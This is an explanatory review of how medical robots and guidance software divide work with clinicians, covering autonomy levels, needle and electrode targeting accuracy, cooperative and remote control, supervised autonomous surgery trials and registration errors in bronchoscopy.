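# Human-in-the-loop guidance of medical robots: clinician control, step-by-step targeting and responsibility for the final position

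## What it means for a robot to suggest and a clinician to decide

Medical robots and guidance programs help clinicians bring an instrument to a chosen point inside the body. Surgeons use them to place electrodes in the brain, take tissue samples from the prostate and shape bone for artificial joints, and dentists use them to drill for implants. Some cut or drill by themselves once a surgeon has started them. Others work out where the instrument should go, or hold a guide that points there, and then wait for the clinician. A *suggestion* is a movement or position that a system proposes and that has no effect until a clinician acts on it or approves it. An *approval step* is the point at which the system waits for the clinician to accept, change or refuse the next movement.

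People often describe such an arrangement as having a "human in the loop". The phrase fits very different machines because it doesn't specify which part of the work the human does, which anyone using or judging such a system needs to know.

### One electrode, from plan to check

Before surgeons can remove the brain tissue that causes a patient's epilepsy, they have to find it. When scans and other noninvasive tests are inconclusive, surgeons can drill small holes in the skull and insert thin recording electrodes deep into the brain. *Robotic Arm Alignment System for Electrode Implantation in Invasive Epilepsy Monitoring* (Shawarba, Zielke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Medical University of Vienna placed 69 such electrodes in nine patients using Cirq, a table-mounted robotic arm made by Brainlab.

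Working at a computer, the team chose a *target* for every electrode, the point in the body that the instrument's tip should reach, and a *planned path*, the line from the entry point to the target. The path had to avoid blood vessels and brain regions with vital functions. The surgeons then fixed the anaesthetised patient's head in a rigid holder and took a fresh magnetic resonance (MRI) scan. The navigation computer used markers at known positions on the holder to match positions on the scan to positions on the patient, a calculation called *registration*. A registration error can displace every path at once, however precisely the robot follows the plan.

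The surgeons checked the paths against the fresh scan and changed them where a vessel lay too close. For each electrode, they selected the path in the software and brought the arm roughly into place, and the arm then lined up its instrument guide with the path. The surgeon made a small cut, drilled through the skull, fixed a bolt in the hole, measured on the plan how far the target lay from the bolt, and pushed the electrode in to that depth. Cirq is a *guide-holding robot*, which means that it aims and holds the guide while the clinician inserts the instrument.

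With the electrodes in place, the team took a *confirmation image*, an MRI scan taken after a movement to show where the instrument is. They compared it with the plan to measure the *tip error*, the straight-line distance between the target and the tip. If the tip misses by Δx, Δy and Δz along the three axes of the scan, the tip error is √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²). In Vienna the mean was 1.79 mm and the largest was 3.0 mm. These results come from only nine patients at one hospital, and a different team with a different scanner may do worse.

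Many hospitals also report *radial error*. *Frameless Stereotaxy in Stereoelectroencephalography Using Intraoperative Computed Tomography* (2025) describes this as the distance from the target to the point where the actual path crosses a plane through the target, perpendicular to the planned path. Radial error ignores depth, so an electrode that follows the planned path exactly but stops 2 mm short has a radial error of zero and a tip error of 2 mm. One that runs 1 mm to the side and stops 1 mm short has a radial error of 1 mm and a tip error of about 1.4 mm.

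The choice of measure therefore changes how accurate a robot looks. *Robotic arm vs. stereotactic frame in deep brain stimulation surgery* (Perera, Roldán Ramos and colleagues, 2025) reports both radial and three-dimensional error for patients in Barcelona who received permanent stimulating electrodes, nearly all of them for Parkinson's disease. With the Neuromate robot, the mean radial error was 1.01 mm and the mean three-dimensional error was 1.23 mm. With a stereotactic frame, the older device that fixes to the head and holds the instrument at set coordinates, they were 1.32 mm and 1.56 mm. These results exclude the robot's first 12 patients, with whom the team was still learning. When those patients were included, the robot's advantage was no longer statistically significant. The team also measured radial error in the horizontal plane of the scan, which is not at right angles to a slanting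 path, so two hospitals can both report "radial error" and mean slightly different distances.

### Four functions, four possible humans in the loop

Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, trace the term "degree of autonomy" to a 1994 international robot vocabulary and note that a proper definition took decades. The definition came from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which issues safety standards for electrical equipment. Its technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC/TR 60601-4-1, 2017) splits a system's work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A person, a machine or both together can perform each function. The report is non-binding guidance for manufacturers. It reserves "autonomous" for full autonomy and recommends using the word with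 care, because in ordinary speech it means only that a machine has a large but unspecified degree of autonomy.

In Vienna, humans were in the loop at all four steps. People generated and selected the paths. During execution, the arm aimed and the surgeon did the drilling and insertion. For monitoring, the team judged an image from the scanner.

Other robots involve the human in fewer of these steps. Biobot's Mona Lisa robot for prostate biopsies proposes where to take samples. The urologist can alter the plan, and the robot then positions the needle guide and a stopper for the needle. In joint replacement, the bone-milling robot TSolution One, formerly ROBODOC, cuts along a path that the system derives from scans of the patient. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) describes the operator's role as approving the path and then monitoring whether the system works correctly.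 The human selects and monitors, while the machine generates and executes. A manufacturer could truthfully claim a human in the loop for both TSolution One and Cirq, although the surgeon watches the robot cut with TSolution One and holds the drill with Cirq.

A person and a computer can share even a single function. In the monkey experiment reported in *A Preliminary Study on the Accuracy of MRI-Guided Thalamic Infusion of AAV2-GFP* (2025), the operator marked the actual position of the tube's tip on the confirmation image, and the ClearPoint navigation software then calculated its distance from the expected position. The result could be no more accurate than the operator's mark. The surgeon's role in selecting a path varies just as much, from comparing three paths and redrawing one to viewing a single proposal and pressing "accept".

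### The levels of autonomy

Most of the literature reduces these functions to one number. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, refined the scale by stating who performs each function. They applied it to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023. They found 49 such robots in 37,981 records.

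| Level | Generates options | Selects | Executes | Monitors | Robots found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | surgeon | surgeon | surgeon | surgeon | outside the review |
| 1, robot assistance | surgeon | surgeon | surgeon, with the robot's help | surgeon, with the robot's help | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | surgeon | surgeon | robot, for one preprogrammed task | robot | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | robot | surgeon, who may revise the plan | robot | robot | 3 (6%) |
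| 4, high autonomy | robot | robot, subject to the surgeon's approval | robot | robot | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | robot | robot | robot | robot | 0 |

The surgeon may supervise at any level. The three robots at level 3 were Mona Lisa, TSolution One and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants.

The scale is clearest where its levels differ in who moves the tool, because a bystander could see the difference. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) sorts dental implant robots into level 1, where the dentist holds the handpiece and the robot constrains its motion, and level 2, where the robot drills under the dentist's supervision.

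Elsewhere, papers grade the same robots differently. Yang and colleagues put robots that merely copy the surgeon's hand movements at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (2024) also puts them at level 0, and counts a surgeon who operates by hand with image guidance as level 1. Lee and colleagues put the AquaBeam robot, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water inside limits that the surgeon has drawn, at level 2. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, use the same scale and repeat the same counts, but put AquaBeam at level 3. They probably differ because the surgeon's drawing can be seen either as a plan that the surgeon generated or as settings from which the machine carries out a plan of its own.

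### Which machines are already autonomous

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, think medicine has already accepted more autonomy than is usually recognized. They place laser eye surgery at level 4, because the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They also place robotic bone milling at level 4, and they cite radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a spot in the head, as a similar case. They consider pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which sense and act for years without a clinician, to be level 5 "in all but name".

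Most of these grades are too high by the definitions in the table. Level 4 requires the machine to both generate and select the plan. But the eye surgeon sets the parameters, and the bone surgeon validates the plan before milling starts, which is why Lee and colleagues place TSolution One at level 3. Gumbs and colleagues instead consider only execution, grading a robot by whether the machine or the surgeon's hand alters the tissue.

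They are right, though, that machines have long carried out treatment in several specialties, which is not reflected in the 86% figure. Lee and colleagues counted only robots whose instruments enter the body, so their review excluded robotic radiotherapy and focused ultrasound. The IEC report covers a wider range of devices. Its worked examples include radiotherapy equipment and the automated defibrillators in public buildings, and its drafters concluded that a device can have a degree of autonomy without being a robot. But in surgery, a clinician still nearly always decides the plan, and the real exception, the pacemaker, is not a surgical tool.

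### Why the levels fit suggestions badly

In the table, the machine takes over execution at level 2 and starts to generate options only at level 3. No row describes a program that proposes a path, or displays an instruction to move the needle two millimetres to the left, but leaves the movement to a human hand. Such a program generates options as a level 3 robot does and executes as a level 0 device does. The percentages also exclude it, because Lee and colleagues left out standalone software and navigation systems without a motor-driven part. Guide-holding robots are a borderline case too. According to Chinzei, who led the project to write the safety standard for surgical robots, the draft standard did not cover ROSA and Neuromate, two robots for brain surgery, unless the manufacturer wished it, because their guides are not supposed to touch the patient.

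Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, propose replacing the single label with four descriptions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the software can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who approves, overrides and answers for it. They also define an "assistant" level, at which a human must confirm a recommendation or motion before anything consequential happens, and they give path suggestions as an example. This level describes the systems discussed here much better, but it is still loosely defined. The paper grades the damping of hand tremor as low autonomy in a table and as assistant in a figure.

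A single autonomy level for a whole procedure is also too coarse. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026), in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, conclude from a review of 60 publications that levels should be assigned to individual tasks, since one operation can mix manual and automated steps. *The robotic PIANO* (2026) recommends that every automated function also come with a statement of the conditions it needs, how it can fail, who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it. This statement is more useful to a clinician at an approval step than a label such as "level 2".

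The levels do not measure difficulty either. Nagy and Haidegger rate the task and the surroundings on separate scales, because the same independence is far easier to achieve on rigid bone than on soft tissue that moves and changes shape. Nor do the levels measure danger, since a suggestion that is wrong by a centimetre is dangerous at any level if the clinician follows it. Chinzei considers this one of the IEC report's most important messages: risk does not necessarily rise or fall with autonomy. The report gives the example of aviation, where airlines often added automation to reduce risk, yet it contributed to fatal accidents.

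### Why the decision stays with the clinician

One reason to leave the decision to a clinician is that anatomy can move during surgery. *Awake versus Asleep Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery* (2018) reports that structures deep in the brain can shift by as much as 2 mm once the surgeon opens the membrane around the brain, often in an unpredictable direction. That is more than the mean tip error in Vienna, so a path that was right on the morning's scan may be wrong by the time the electrode goes in. This is a reason to check the anatomy again, but it supports a human decision only where the clinician notices the shift and the machine does not detect it.

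Khanna and colleagues add that even routine operations bring unexpected events, findings that change the purpose of the operation, and anatomy that earlier surgery has altered. Surgeons handle these with practical knowledge that they cannot fully put into words, and Khanna and colleagues doubt that software can reproduce it. They made this forecast about AI in early 2025 and supported it with argument, not a trial.

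The remaining reasons for leaving the decision to a clinician would apply even if the robot never missed its target. Patients have to agree to their treatment, and Khanna and colleagues want them to be told beforehand what the system can do, what its risks are and how much the operator will be involved. For Wu and colleagues, whether a technically feasible movement is appropriate depends partly on the patient's preferences and tolerance. Someone also has to answer for the result. Lee and colleagues observe that with today's level 2 and level 3 robots, the surgeon must review and decide what the machine will do, which limits risk but places responsibility on the surgeon. They think this may be adequate for the robots now on sale, but doubt it will be enough for more autonomous ones.

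## Choosing which movements the clinician keeps

A surgeon can be responsible for a whole procedure without making every movement in it. Designers have divided the movements between surgeon and robot in five main ways, which the table compares using the IEC's four functions.

| Arrangement | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors | What the clinician sees and feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | software | user | user | software and user | instructions beside the live image; the tool in the hand |
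| Guide-holding robot | clinician, with planning software | clinician | robot aims, clinician inserts | clinician, on scans | the plan and the scans; the tissue's own resistance |
| Cooperative control | clinician sets the target, software works out the steering | clinician sets the speed, software the direction | both, on the same instrument | both | scans; resistance that software has altered |
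| Remote control with compensation | clinician, with corrections from software | clinician | robot | both | scans or video; force that the machine transmits or computes |
| Supervised autonomy | software | software, sometimes the clinician | robot | software, with the clinician ready to take over | video |

### Advice only

Software that guides someone using an ultrasound probe leaves every movement to the user. To image the heart, the user has to find the right spot on the chest and the right angle, and the ribs, the patient's build and breathing all make this harder. The software analyses the live image and displays the next movement to make. Bad advice usually causes only a delay, because the probe stays outside the body and the user can try again, so researchers can safely run large trials with beginners.

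The main trial tested Caption Guidance, which in 2020 became the first FDA-authorized program for guiding image acquisition in real time. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then scanned 240 patients at two US hospitals. A blinded panel of heart-ultrasound experts judged the images good enough to assess the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and any fluid around the heart in 98.8% of patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%. The panel did not judge whether anyone reached the right diagnosis.

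Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested a rival program, HeartFocus, in Bordeaux and New York, again with eight nurses and 240 patients, in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*. The nurses had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. An oval on the screen showed where the probe was, and a white arrow showed where it should be. When the two matched and the image was good enough, the nurse held still and the program recorded. An expert also scanned every patient without guidance, and five cardiologists assessed both scans without knowing who had made them.

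All 240 nurse scans were good enough for the four main assessments. The weakest result was for the inferior vena cava, a large vein that enters the heart. The cardiologists could assess its size in 78.3% of the nurses' scans and 98.3% of the experts'. The trial was not randomized, but this matters less than usual because each patient was scanned by both a nurse and an expert.

The program also offered three ways to record. The cardiologists found that 99.7% of the automatically recorded clips were of diagnostic quality, but only 40.5% of those that nurses recorded manually. The nurses probably recorded manually mostly when the program had failed to find a good view, so the manual clips would have come from the hardest cases. The difference therefore doesn't prove that the software is better than nurses at identifying good images.

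Guidance does not help every beginner. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) compared scans that 14 novices and 10 emergency medicine residents made with and without AI assistance. Only the residents' images improved. An instruction to tilt the probe may help only someone who has learned how much to tilt it, and the nurses had a chance to learn this on their practice patients. The review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2026) reports that randomized trials have found that novices image the heart faster or better with guidance, and that researchers have also tested guidance for the lungs, the urinary system and the abdominal aorta. Most of these studies also measured image adequacy after brief training.

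### Guide-holding robots

A wrong needle movement can injure the patient, so many designers let a robot fix the direction and leave the insertion to the clinician. The surgeons in Vienna used Cirq this way. The clinician feels the tissue directly, can stop at any moment and can pull the instrument out without the robot's help.

The drawback is that the robot's accuracy applies only to the guide. The needle can still bend in soft tissue or push the target out of place. Antoniou, Evripidou and colleagues (2025), in *Low‐Complexity Robotic Device for Magnetic Resonance Imaging‐Guided Needle Biopsy*, aligned a guide to within 0.5 mm, but about 30% of the manual punctures in a gel model were off-centre, which they attributed mainly to the operator's technique. Errors can be larger in patients. Wartenberg (2018), in *Towards Hands-On Cooperative Control for Closed-Loop MRI-Guided Targeted Prostate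 Biopsy*, cites clinical trials in which physicians pushed biopsy needles through a robot-aligned guide and missed by an average of 6.6 mm (standard deviation 5.1 mm). The Vienna electrodes landed much closer to their targets, probably partly because a bolt in the skull held each one on its line.

### Cooperative control

Wartenberg used *cooperative control*, in which the clinician and robot move the same instrument at once, each controlling part of the motion. The physician pushed the needle by hand and controlled its speed, while the robot steered it by controlling its rotation.

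One sensor measured the push of the hand and another the resistance on the needle. If F is the push minus the resistance, the robot advanced the needle at a speed of

v = v_max × (1 − 0.9e^(−λF)),

where v_max is the highest speed allowed and λ sets how sharply the speed responds to force. When the hand only just overcame the resistance, the needle moved at a tenth of its maximum speed, and a harder push brought it closer to the maximum. It also continued at a tenth of the maximum when the resistance exceeded the push, as long as the hand was still pushing. Wartenberg added this slow advance to avoid jerky motion. The needle stopped when the hand stopped pushing or the tip reached the target depth.

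The needle's tip was bevelled, or cut at a slant, so tissue pushed it to one side as it advanced. Spinning the needle steadily largely cancels out these sideways pushes. To steer, the robot slowed the spin whenever the slant faced the direction that would bend the needle towards the target. It slowed the spin more when the predicted miss was larger relative to the needle's maximum bend.

In the laboratory, two cameras at right angles replaced the MRI scanner and tracked the needle through a soft plastic block to targets about 125 mm deep. Wartenberg measured the error across the needle's path as a root mean square (the square root of the average squared error), which gives large misses extra weight. When the robot worked alone, the error was 9.30 mm in ten insertions without steering and 3.79 mm in ten with steering. Five people new to the task then made ten steered insertions each under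 cooperative control, with mean errors between 2.90 and 3.50 mm. The root mean square error for all steered insertions, robot-only and cooperative, was 3.56 mm.

None of the five participants' errors differed significantly from the autonomous robot's, with p-values from 0.25 to 0.80. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference existed. These high values mean the experiment found no good evidence of a difference, but they don't show that the two methods are equally accurate. The participants' errors had standard deviations of roughly 1 mm. If the robot's errors varied as much, comparing ten insertions by a participant with ten by the robot would leave the average difference uncertain by about 1 mm in either direction, which is more than a quarter of the total error.

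*Closed-Loop Active Compensation for Needle Deflection and Target Shift* (2018), the journal article on the experiment, nevertheless describes the improvement as "equivalent". To show equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out. Still, the results don't suggest that the human hand made the needle less accurate.

The beginners in the experiment had little opportunity to disturb the steering, because they could not change the needle's direction. Wartenberg observes that, for the tissue, a cooperative insertion is simply one at varying speed. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that beginners who set the speed in a uniform plastic block did not noticeably disturb the steering. Speed may matter more in real tissue, where a clinician who inserts the needle slowly might lose some accuracy. *Robotic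 assistance for skull base biopsy* (2025) cites experiments on cow hearts in which faster insertion caused less cracking in the tissue and improved precision, though it adds that slow updates from the navigation system limit how fast a needle can safely go.

Two further tests came closer to clinical conditions. In 20 cooperative insertions, the software moved the target sideways by 1 to 10 mm once the needle touched the block. The robot compensated well for shifts up to about 5 mm, but accuracy fell as the shift approached the limit of how far the needle could bend. Inside an MRI scanner at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, five insertions into an artificial model of pelvic tissue had an error of 3.42 mm. Each time, the robot also detected when the needle pierced a membrane and gave the user a signal through the hand. In separate tests on layered blocks, it detected 14 of 15 transitions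 and missed a deep one.

### Remote control with machine compensation

Sometimes the clinician cannot comfortably stay beside the needle, because X-ray imaging exposes staff to radiation and an MRI scanner leaves little room for hands. The clinician can then operate a handle at a distance while a robot copies the movement. The robot can also add corrections, for instance to follow a liver that moves with each breath.

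In *Respiratory Motion Compensation and Haptic Feedback for X-ray-Guided Teleoperated Robotic Needle Insertion* (2025), Cordón-Avila, Selim and Abayazid built such a system for an artificial liver. An external sensor tracked the breathing motion, a model estimated the position of the target inside, and the robot kept the needle aligned with it. The user pushed a handle that became harder to move as the needle approached the target. At the target, a force called a "virtual wall" pushed back against the user.

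The artificial liver's breathing motion was paused during each of the five insertions, so the robot followed that motion before the needle went in but not while it advanced. The average distance between the tip and the target's edge was 8.91 mm, and individual errors ranged from 1.39 to 16.64 mm. The three insertions at one target location missed by 10 to 17 mm, and the two at another missed by less than 5 mm. This pattern suggests an error in the initial alignment more than an unsteady hand, although five insertions are too few to be sure. The virtual wall could not have warned the user of such an error, because the computer placed it at the target's calculated position.

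Curiel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Master-Slave Robot Manipulator for Needle-Based Teleoperation in MRI Chamber*, connected the operator's controls to the needle through fluid-filled tubes, which carry force in both directions and so can give the operator a more direct sense of touch. They distinguish four kinds of control. In manual control, the operator's hand drives the needle, and in digital control, motors do. Hybrid control assigns some motions to the hand and others to the motors, or switches between the two. Collaborative control combines hand and motors on the same motion.

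In bench tests, a motor added a vibration of 20 cycles per second to the operator's push, which reduced the needle's bending and the force on an artificial skin by 25 to 50%. The motors could also override the operator's movement. When pressure in the tubes rose above a limit, suggesting that the needle was pressing sideways against something, the motors gave way and absorbed the movement before it reached the tissue. In a live pig, the team used only manual control. The surgeon saw on the MRI image that the needle had missed the centre of its target, drew it back slightly, changed the angle and reached the centre on the next attempt.

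The division of movements can also change during a procedure. In *Using Robotics to Improve Transcatheter Edge-to-Edge Repair of the Mitral Valve*, Pistorius, Nayar and colleagues (2025) studied a repair in which a cardiologist stops a heart valve from leaking by clipping its two flaps together. The clip travels through a vein on three nested tubes, and moving one tube by hand can accidentally move another. The team divided the delivery into eight steps and gave the operator a game controller with four modes, each enabling only the motions intended for its steps. When the operator rotated the clip, the robot also moved it back and forth to release friction, a movement operators otherwise make by hand.

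In a silicone heart, steering by hand accidentally pushed the innermost tube out by an average of 6 mm, while the team detected no such movement with the robot. Unwanted rotation of the clip fell from 28° by hand to 6° with the robot. At the middle of the valve, the most common site for a clip, the robotic procedure took 52% as long as the manual one, and the spread of clip positions shrank from 15 mm to 4 mm. But at one of the two other sites, the robotic placements were more spread out than the manual ones. A single operator, who had helped develop the system, did all the manual trials before the robotic ones, so practice may have improved the robotic results. Even with the control modes, ultrasound does not show whether the clip has fully caught both flaps.

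### Supervised autonomy

A robot can also perform a sequence of movements while a clinician watches. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SRT-H* on the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. They trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. The public dataset *ImitateCholec* divides this phase into 17 tasks and includes recordings of operators recovering from mistakes.

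The system's planner uses the camera images to write an instruction in ordinary language, which a second program turns into robot movements. The instruction can name the next task or correct an error, as in "move the left gripper closer to me". To teach the corrections, the team deliberately put the robot into bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to recover. A video on the team's project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), shows the robot about to clip both tubes at once until the planner redirects it to one.

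The robot completed the phase on all eight gallbladders it had not seen before. People loaded new clips and changed its tools, but all corrections to its movements came from the system's own planner. A human can also give corrections by voice, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, but this test did not measure how well a surgeon could correct the robot that way. The robot was slower than a surgeon.

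Eight successes out of eight do not rule out a high failure rate, since a robot that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row. Long procedures also make reliability harder. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from errors, it would finish all of them only 84% of the time, which is why the team built in recovery. The tissue had been removed from the animals, so it did not bleed or move with breathing, although the robot coped with a red dye that imitated blood.

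In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on 849 recordings of surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments, then tested it on live rabbits. It removed the appendix in three of four animals, and the controller stopped the fourth run. The surgeon could take back control, and the electric cutting tool worked only if an operator had enabled it. The surgeon also told the robot when to move to the next phase, because the software meant to recognize the phases failed with the camera used in the live operations.

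### What a hand on the needle adds

Designers who have the physician insert the needle by hand usually argue that this is safer, because the physician can feel the tissue, stay beside the patient and stop the insertion. Critics can reply that manual insertion introduces its own errors, such as the off-centre punctures made through Antoniou and colleagues' accurately placed guide.

Wartenberg's results weaken the critics' case for removing the clinician's hand. His robot missed by 9.30 mm when it inserted an unsteered needle with no human hand involved. Steering from images removed more than half of that error, and it worked about as well when people set the speed. For a needle that bends in soft tissue, adding steering therefore matters more than removing the clinician's hand. The mitral valve experiment supports the critics, since much of the manual error came from controls that moved parts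 the operator had not meant to move.

The safety argument has less evidence behind it. Wartenberg measured how close the needle came to its target, but did not test whether a physician would notice a needle heading towards a blood vessel and stop it in time. In his design, releasing a foot pedal cut the motors, but a physician who eased off without letting go would still advance the needle slowly. In an emergency, staff would have had to slide the whole robot back to remove the needle, so Wartenberg recommended a new drive that would let them disconnect it more easily. A physician who pushes a needle through a simple guide has neither problem.

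Holding the instrument is most valuable when it gives the clinician information that the computer lacks and the clinician can act on it at once. For example, resistance from tissue can reveal that the needle has hit something unexpected. The force from an artificial wall cannot reveal an error in the plan or the registration, because the computer calculates that force from the planned target. This is a reason to prefer direct or faithfully transmitted touch over an artificial wall, and to give the clinician a new image where touch is unreliable.

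| Situation | Arrangement to consider | Strongest evidence discussed here | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool stays outside the body and the user can try again | Advice only | Trials with 240 patients, measuring image quality | Did users with the same amount of training succeed with it? |
| Bone or a fixed bolt keeps the instrument on its line | Guide-holding robot | Electrodes in patients | How far from the target do instruments end up after insertion by hand? |
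| The needle may bend, and the clinician can stay beside the patient | Cooperative control | Artificial tissue, including tests in an MRI scanner | Does the needle stop when the hand relaxes, and how quickly can it come out? |
| Radiation or lack of space keeps the clinician away | Remote control with compensation | Artificial organs and a manually controlled test in a live pig | Does the handle transmit real force, and did the target move during testing? |
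| The task follows a known sequence and a surgeon can watch throughout | Supervised autonomy, for now in research | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body and four live rabbits | How often did people have to intervene, and could they do so in time? |

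## Planning the path and matching the plan to the patient

Whether a clinician or a robot moves the instrument, the team must first plan a path and register the scan to the patient, and either step can introduce errors.

### From scan to approved path

The simplest planning software only calculates the geometry, and the clinician makes the choices. An early example controlled Robopsy, a small needle robot that sits on the patient's skin. *Development and evaluation of a new image-based user interface* (Seitel, Walsh and colleagues, 2009) describes a version in which the user clicked on the entry point and the target in a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray image), and the software calculated the needle's angles and depth. Users of the previous version had to measure these on the scanner's console and type them in.

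Newer software also proposes the path. In robotic bronchoscopy, a physician steers a thin robotic tube, or catheter, through the airways to sample a nodule, a small spot in the lung that may be cancer. The planning software maps the airways from a CT scan and suggests a route. *Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions* (Kanchustambham, 2026) recommends scan slices no thicker than 1 mm, because thicker ones make the airway map much less accurate.

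In *Best practices in shape-sensing robotic bronchoscopy with mobile cone beam computed tomography*, Casal and Casal (2026) describe how they adjust the computer's route. Often no airway leads straight to the nodule, so the needle has to pierce an airway wall and cross some lung tissue. They pick an exit point from which the needle will miss blood vessels, and they prefer a steep angle because a needle at a shallow angle may follow the airway instead of leaving it. If the lining of the lung lies behind the nodule, they choose an angle at which a needle that overshoots would run along the lining, not through it. They save at least two routes per nodule in case the catheter cannot enter the first airway.

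### Matching the scan to the patient

Registration needs features that the system can locate both on the scan and in the room. In *Feasibility, safety and accuracy of a CT-guided robotic assistance*, Guiu, De Baère and colleagues (2021) tested a liver-needle robot in pigs. They stuck a reference device to the skin. It had four markers that showed up on the CT scan and reflective spheres that a camera could track. The software found the markers on the scan, and the operator checked each one and corrected its position where necessary.

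To match the markers, software typically looks for the rotation R and shift t that make

Σ |R sᵢ + t − rᵢ|²

as small as possible, where sᵢ is the position of marker i on the scan and rᵢ is its position in the room. Any mismatch left at the markers shows how well they fit, but it is not the error at the target. If the skin under all four markers slides 3 mm to the left after the scan, the markers still fit perfectly and the whole plan lands 3 mm too far left.

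Surface registration uses the shape of the body instead. For example, a clinician traces the patient's face with a tracked pointer, and the software fits the traced points to the skin on the scan. A team can also take a new image with the equipment in place. *Interactive Multi‐Stage Robotic Positioner for Intra‐Operative MRI‐Guided Stereotactic Neurosurgery* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that sits on the skull inside an MRI scanner, so one scan can locate both the robot and the target.

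In bronchoscopy, the airways are the landmarks. The physician confirms the position of the main fork of the windpipe and drives the catheter into branches on both sides so the software can line up the airway map with the patient. In Intuitive's Ion robot, an optical fibre in the catheter's wall measures the catheter's shape and position hundreds of times a second.

### How large the errors are

Marker error arises when the software or camera locates a marker slightly wrongly. It is hard to separate from a robot's other errors, but tests by He and colleagues indicate its rough size. Their robot's error was below 0.8 mm on the laboratory bench and below 1.7 mm in model skulls inside the MRI scanner, where the team had to locate the robot from markers on the image. Marker error probably explains part of the difference. A small error in angle also shifts a target more the farther it is from the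 pivot of the tilt. If the match is tilted by 1°, a target 90 mm from the pivot appears about 1.6 mm from its true position. The usual targets for deep brain stimulation are on average 90 mm deep, according to He and colleagues, who consider 3 mm the limit for electrode error in this treatment.

If the reference frame slips after registration, the entire plan shifts by the same amount, so this error has no typical value. The bronchoscopy robot attaches magnetically to a connector on the patient's breathing tube. Casal and Casal warn that if the two separate, the physician has to repeat the registration.

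Breathing moves organs much further. Revelo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Additional Accuracy Gained by Cone Beam CT in Shape-Sensing Robotic Bronchoscopy*, cite a trial in which lung nodules moved 17.6 mm on average between a full breath in and a full breath out. Holding the breath at the same point each time removes most of this movement. Guiu and colleagues gave their pigs a muscle relaxant and switched off the ventilator at the end of a breath out. Targets in the liver then returned to within an average of 0.61 mm of their earlier position. Still, the mean tip error over all 43 needle insertions was 4.2 mm, compared with 2 mm in a motionless model. Since the breath-holds were repeatable, much of the extra error probably came from the needle bending or pushing the liver as it went in.

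According to He and colleagues, the brain can shift by up to 10–30 mm after a surgeon opens the skull. *Awake versus Asleep Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery* reports a shift of only 2 mm for deep structures. The larger figure is a worst case, and the brain's surface probably moves more than its deep parts, so 2 mm may be the better guide for a deep electrode.

### A 3 mm error that the display cannot show

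Suppose a target lies 100 mm deep along a straight path, but a registration error makes the system place it at 103 mm. The needle's tip is at 98 mm, so the display shows 5 mm to go and the system suggests advancing the needle that far. The clinician approves, the tip stops at 103 mm, and the display reads zero, but the true tip error has grown from 2 mm to 3 mm.

Let p be the position of the needle tip, t the true position of the target and e the registration error. The system calculates the remaining distance as p − (t + e). When this reaches zero, the real error, p − t, equals e. Repeating the correction can remove errors in how the needle moved, but it can't remove e, because the system calculates zero again and suggests no movement.

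A new image solves the problem if it shows both the tip and the target, because the clinician can then measure p − t directly and see that the needle is 3 mm too deep. An image that shows only the needle doesn't help, and if the software draws the old target on top of it, the needle will appear to be on target when it is still 3 mm too deep.

### Why the lung no longer matches its scan

This hidden error can become large in bronchoscopy. For the planning scan, the patient is awake and holds a deep breath, which opens the airways and makes them easier to map. During the procedure, the patient is under anaesthesia and a ventilator supplies smaller breaths. *Advanced Imaging for Robotic Bronchoscopy* (2023) notes that the lungs therefore hold much less air than they did on the scan. Parts of them can also collapse. Revelo and colleagues found some collapse in 48% of patients on the first scan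 taken during the procedure, about five minutes after it began.

Physicians call the resulting mismatch *CT-to-body divergence*. According to Kanchustambham, it typically displaces the nodule by 5–15 mm, so the map can show the tool inside a nodule that it has missed. The robot's steadiness does not prevent this error. *Robotic bronchoscopy in early lung cancer* (2026) notes that the catheter can stay exactly at the planned position while the nodule lies elsewhere.

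Revelo and colleagues measured the effect in 102 nodules at Ohio State University. Before inserting the needle, the physician steered the catheter until the planned target was centred on the robot's screen. A scan then showed the needle at the centre of the real nodule in only 27 cases and completely outside it in 30.

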